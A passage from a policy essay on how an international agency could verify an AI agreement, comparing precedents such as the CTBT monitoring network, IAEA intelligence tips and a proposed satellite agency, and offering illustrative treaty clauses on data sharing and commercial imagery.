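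The Soviet Union objected that the agency would monitor states without any link to actual disarmament. In 1982 the General Assembly asked for practical arrangements by 126 votes to 9, with the United States among 11 abstentions. The Soviet Union, which had previously abstained, voted against. The Secretary-General reported in 1983 that the Assembly would have to choose a process and a legal framework for creating the agency, but the Assembly never did so. The nearest successor was a regional center in Spain, which the Western European Union, a defense organization, opened in the 1990s to interpret satellite images, many of them commercial. The center did what the French plan had proposed as a first stage, but only for a small group of allies.

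Some of the American objections would be weaker today. An agency created for a single AI agreement would know what to look for and could buy many of its images. The objections about secret sources and decision-making are still serious, and the test-ban treaty and the IAEA deal with them in different ways.

### The test-ban network

The CTBT gives every member access to the same measurements. Its network, when complete, will have 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories around the world. The stations record vibrations in the ground, sound in the oceans, very low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. They send their data to a center in Vienna, which passes the raw data and its own analysis to member states. Each government, not the center, decides whether an event was a nuclear test, and any of them can ask for an inspection once the treaty is in force. Members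 share the cost on a scale based mainly on the size of their economies.

More than 20 seismic stations detected North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006, although its yield was below one kiloton. Shared data can also clear an innocent state. In August 1997, American officials suspected a Russian nuclear test at Novaya Zemlya after sensors recorded a small tremor. Seismologists working with data from several countries located the tremor under the Kara Sea, about 130 kilometers from the test site. That autumn, the CIA announced that the event was almost certainly not nuclear. Russia would have found it much harder to answer the charge if only American agencies had held the data.

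The network depends on the countries that host its stations. After an accident during a Russian weapons test killed several people in August 2019, some Russian stations stopped sending radiation data. A Russian official said that sending the data was voluntary, which was fair because the treaty was not yet in force.

Stations in other countries can detect the vibrations a nuclear explosion sends through the earth without the cooperation of the government responsible. A data center sends out no comparable signal, so a network for monitoring AI could copy the test-ban rule on sharing data much more easily than it could obtain measurements that don't depend on the monitored government.

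### Intelligence that states give the IAEA

The IAEA has inspectors and buys satellite images, but it has no intelligence service, so it has needed tips from governments to find secret nuclear sites. In February 1993 American officials showed the agency's board satellite photographs of two sites at Yongbyon where North Korea appeared to be hiding nuclear waste. The board called for an inspection. North Korea refused, and in March announced it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The episode shows that the American government was too pessimistic in 1979 about sharing satellite evidence with an international body. But the American government chose which photographs to show and could have withheld them all.

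A state can also supply bad evidence. In early 2003 the United States gave the agency documents that seemed to show Iraq buying uranium from Niger. The agency's experts soon concluded that they were forgeries. One letter carried the signature of a foreign minister who had left office in 1989. The agency's head, Mohamed ElBaradei, reported this to the Security Council on 7 March, and the United States and its allies invaded Iraq less than two weeks later. The agency exposed the forgeries quickly because it could check names and dates against public records, but it had no power to make governments act on its findings.

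Documents about Iran were harder to judge. In 2005 American officials showed the agency files, reportedly from a stolen laptop, that described work on a nuclear warhead. Iran called them fabrications. The agency could not give Iran copies of some documents because the governments that supplied them would not allow it. By 2011 the agency had information from more than ten states as well as its own findings, and judged the material credible overall. In 2015 it concluded that Iran had run a coordinated weapons effort before the end of 2003. Iran still denied this.

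Protecting the sources made it harder for Iran to answer the evidence and easier to dismiss it as invented. The inquiry also took ten years, whereas an AI agency would have to judge a tip about a secret training run within days.

### Designs for an AI agency

The MIRI draft relies mainly on national intelligence services, the approach the United States wanted in 1979. Its technical body would give the United States and China everything that parties share. As the only initial members of the Executive Council, the two countries would also pay the body's regular budget. They could invite other parties to closed discussions and show them sensitive information, but would not have to.

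This arrangement could discourage the sharing it depends on. Suppose Japan learns of an undeclared cluster in China and tells the technical body. Chinese officials would receive Japan's evidence and could start looking for its source. A Chinese engineer who reported hidden chips could be identified in a similar way. Another paragraph allows the body to reveal a whistleblower's identity only when strictly necessary, but the draft does not specify which rule prevails. Scher and colleagues recognize that intelligence agencies will share only if the risk to their methods is small, and elsewhere they cite the common practice of letting the agency that supplies a secret decide who else receives it. Applying that practice here would fix much of the problem.

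Andersson Sundén and colleagues want a neutral agency to do more of the monitoring. In their data on past agreements, 47.4 percent of multilateral inspection arrangements use an institution's inspectors, compared with 4.9 percent of bilateral ones. They argue that hundreds of states cannot easily organize inspections of one another, and that a violator would have a harder time dismissing a neutral body's findings as political. Institutional inspectors also use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as inspectors whom states send to each other.

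The proposal's main innovation is an automatic trigger. The agency could start a challenge inspection if its monitoring data showed something abnormal, without waiting for a government to accuse anyone. According to the proposal, states have tended not to request such inspections when a great power backs the suspect. A small country that depends on China for trade, for example, might not want to accuse it.

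Hiring inspectors would be difficult because AI companies pay much more than international agencies. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put inspectors' pay at the IAEA and the chemical weapons organization at $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million. But 100 inspectors paid at the bottom of the industry range would cost $50 million a year, which is small compared with the cost of a large data center. Governments might accept that total more easily than they would accept paying inspectors more than ministers.

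The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, describes a more modest design. A developer would notify its own government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the company supplying the chips would confirm the notice before starting the job. With these notices, an international body could recognize a customer that had divided its work among several countries, but it would learn little about a government that trained a model on its own undeclared chips.

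The table compares these designs with the older ones.

| Design | Who collects | Who sees raw data | Who can start a check | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French satellite agency | States at first, then the agency | Agency staff; other access unsettled | Treaty parties or the Security Council | Unsettled |
| Test-ban network | Stations in many countries | All members | Any member, once in force | All members |
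| IAEA | Inspectors, with tips from states | Mainly agency staff | Agency staff or its board | All members |
| MIRI draft | National agencies and the technical body | The United States and China | Any party can ask, but both countries must approve an inspection | The United States and China at first |
| Uppsala proposal | A new agency | Not specified | An automatic trigger or any party | Not specified |
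| Advance notice of training | Developers and chip providers | A government or international body | Not specified | Not specified |

In the MIRI draft, the countries that fund the monitoring agency are also the ones that see all of its results. If more parties contributed to the budget, they would have a stronger claim to those results, and the agency would be less vulnerable if the United States or China stopped paying.

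### Secret sources, forgeries and vetoes

An agency can protect a source by using a tip only to decide where to send inspectors, but this works only if the inspectors can get in. If China vetoed the inspection, the agency would have a tip it could not publish and no evidence of its own.

The same procedure offers some protection against forgery. A government can now fake a convincing satellite image with AI tools, but the agency can order its own image of the same place from another supplier. Faked purchase records or messages would be harder to test, especially if only one government claimed to have the originals. Before it reports a violation, the agency should have at least one piece of evidence that it collected itself.

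Automatic triggers would spare small countries from making accusations, but they could raise too many false alarms. Suppose the agency checks 1,000 data centers once a day and an honest site looks abnormal in one reading out of 1,000. The agency would have 365 false alarms a year. To stay within a quota of twenty inspections, it would need a rate of no more than one false alarm in about 18,000 readings. The agency would therefore have to respond to most alarms first with a question or a request for records.

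A trigger also moves the political argument earlier, to when the threshold is set. A great power that couldn't block an individual inspection would try to set the threshold high enough that its own sites never crossed it. It could also refuse to let the inspectors in, or stop sending data, as Russia did in 2019. The other parties would at least know who had refused, and none of them would have had to make the accusation.

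### What commercial satellites can replace

The space powers' advantage has been shrinking for decades. Hubert Curien, the head of France's space agency, argued in *European Satellite Surveillance Urged by France's CNES Head* (1981) that the superpowers no longer had a monopoly on high-quality surveillance from space. In *Verification Systems from Outer Space* (1994), Yasuaki Hashimoto of Japan's National Institute for Defense Studies called for a revived satellite agency that would also use civilian satellites. International inspectors have since used such images. UNMOVIC (2004), the UN commission that inspected Iraq for banned weapons, described using imagery to map sites and assess what their buildings were for. It also exchanged images with the IAEA.

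A shared agency could use commercial satellite images to monitor known AI sites fairly cheaply. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of at most 1,325 data centers worldwide above 10 megawatts. If an image cost $500, weekly images of all of them would cost about $34 million a year. Searching for undeclared sites would cost much more. At $10 per square kilometer, a single set of detailed images covering China would cost about $96 million, and analysts would still have to pick out the data centers. The agency could save money by searching near power lines and substations first. These prices are illustrative, but searching a whole country would cost more than monitoring known sites at any realistic price.

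Commercial satellite images would not help much with small clusters, and they leave the agency dependent on the governments that license the satellites. The American government has restricted access to such images without jamming anything. In 2001 it bought exclusive rights to one company's images of Afghanistan, and in March 2025 it briefly cut off Ukraine's access to commercial images it had been providing. Commercial imagery therefore narrows the gap for large sites if the agency can buy from companies in several countries.

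### Two clauses for an agreement with many parties

The first option extends the non-interference promise to shared and hired equipment. The CFE Treaty is a precedent for covering shared equipment, because it protected "multinational" technical means. Both texts below are illustrations, like the earlier sample clauses.

> A Party may verify compliance with its own technical means, means it shares with other Parties, or images it buys. No Party shall interfere with these means, or with those of the technical body, when they are used to verify compliance without entering another Party's territory, airspace or computer networks. No Party shall prevent a company under its jurisdiction from selling images of a suspected site to the technical body.

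The last sentence covers the legal and commercial ways of withholding images that a ban on jamming would miss. It would be a burden on the United States, which would have to give up some control over its satellite companies. Commercial satellites also serve armies, and in 2022 a Russian diplomat told a UN committee that civilian satellites helping Ukraine could become legitimate targets. A country at war would be reluctant to spare a satellite just because it also photographed data centers. The technical body could reduce the risk of attack by hiring several satellites and telling all parties which ones it was using.

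This clause would mainly help countries such as France, Japan and India, which have satellites or could afford to share them. A country without analysts would gain more from the second option, a right to the agency's findings.

> The technical body shall give every Party its findings on a suspected violation within 72 hours of reaching them, with the evidence and its degree of confidence in them. It may withhold details that would identify a person or reveal how a Party obtained information. If it does, it shall say so and shall not give those details to any other Party. It shall not report a violation unless it has collected some of the evidence itself and the accused Party has had a chance to respond.

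The UN General Assembly's 1986 principles on civilian remote sensing provide a limited precedent. They let a state photograph another from space without permission, but entitle the photographed state to buy the data on reasonable terms. The principles cover only natural resources, land use and the environment, so extending them to arms control would be a considerable step.

The United States and China would lose the automatic right to see everything the technical body receives, including other parties' secrets. They would keep their own intelligence services, and other countries would have less reason to withhold tips. Smaller states would have to trust the body's decisions about what to withhold, but they would learn of a suspected violation even if neither power wanted to publicize it.

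The right would be of little use if the technical body needed the council's permission to report, because the MIRI draft's voting rule would let either the United States or China suppress a finding against itself. The body's staff would need authority to report findings to the parties without the council's approval, and the council would decide only on penalties.
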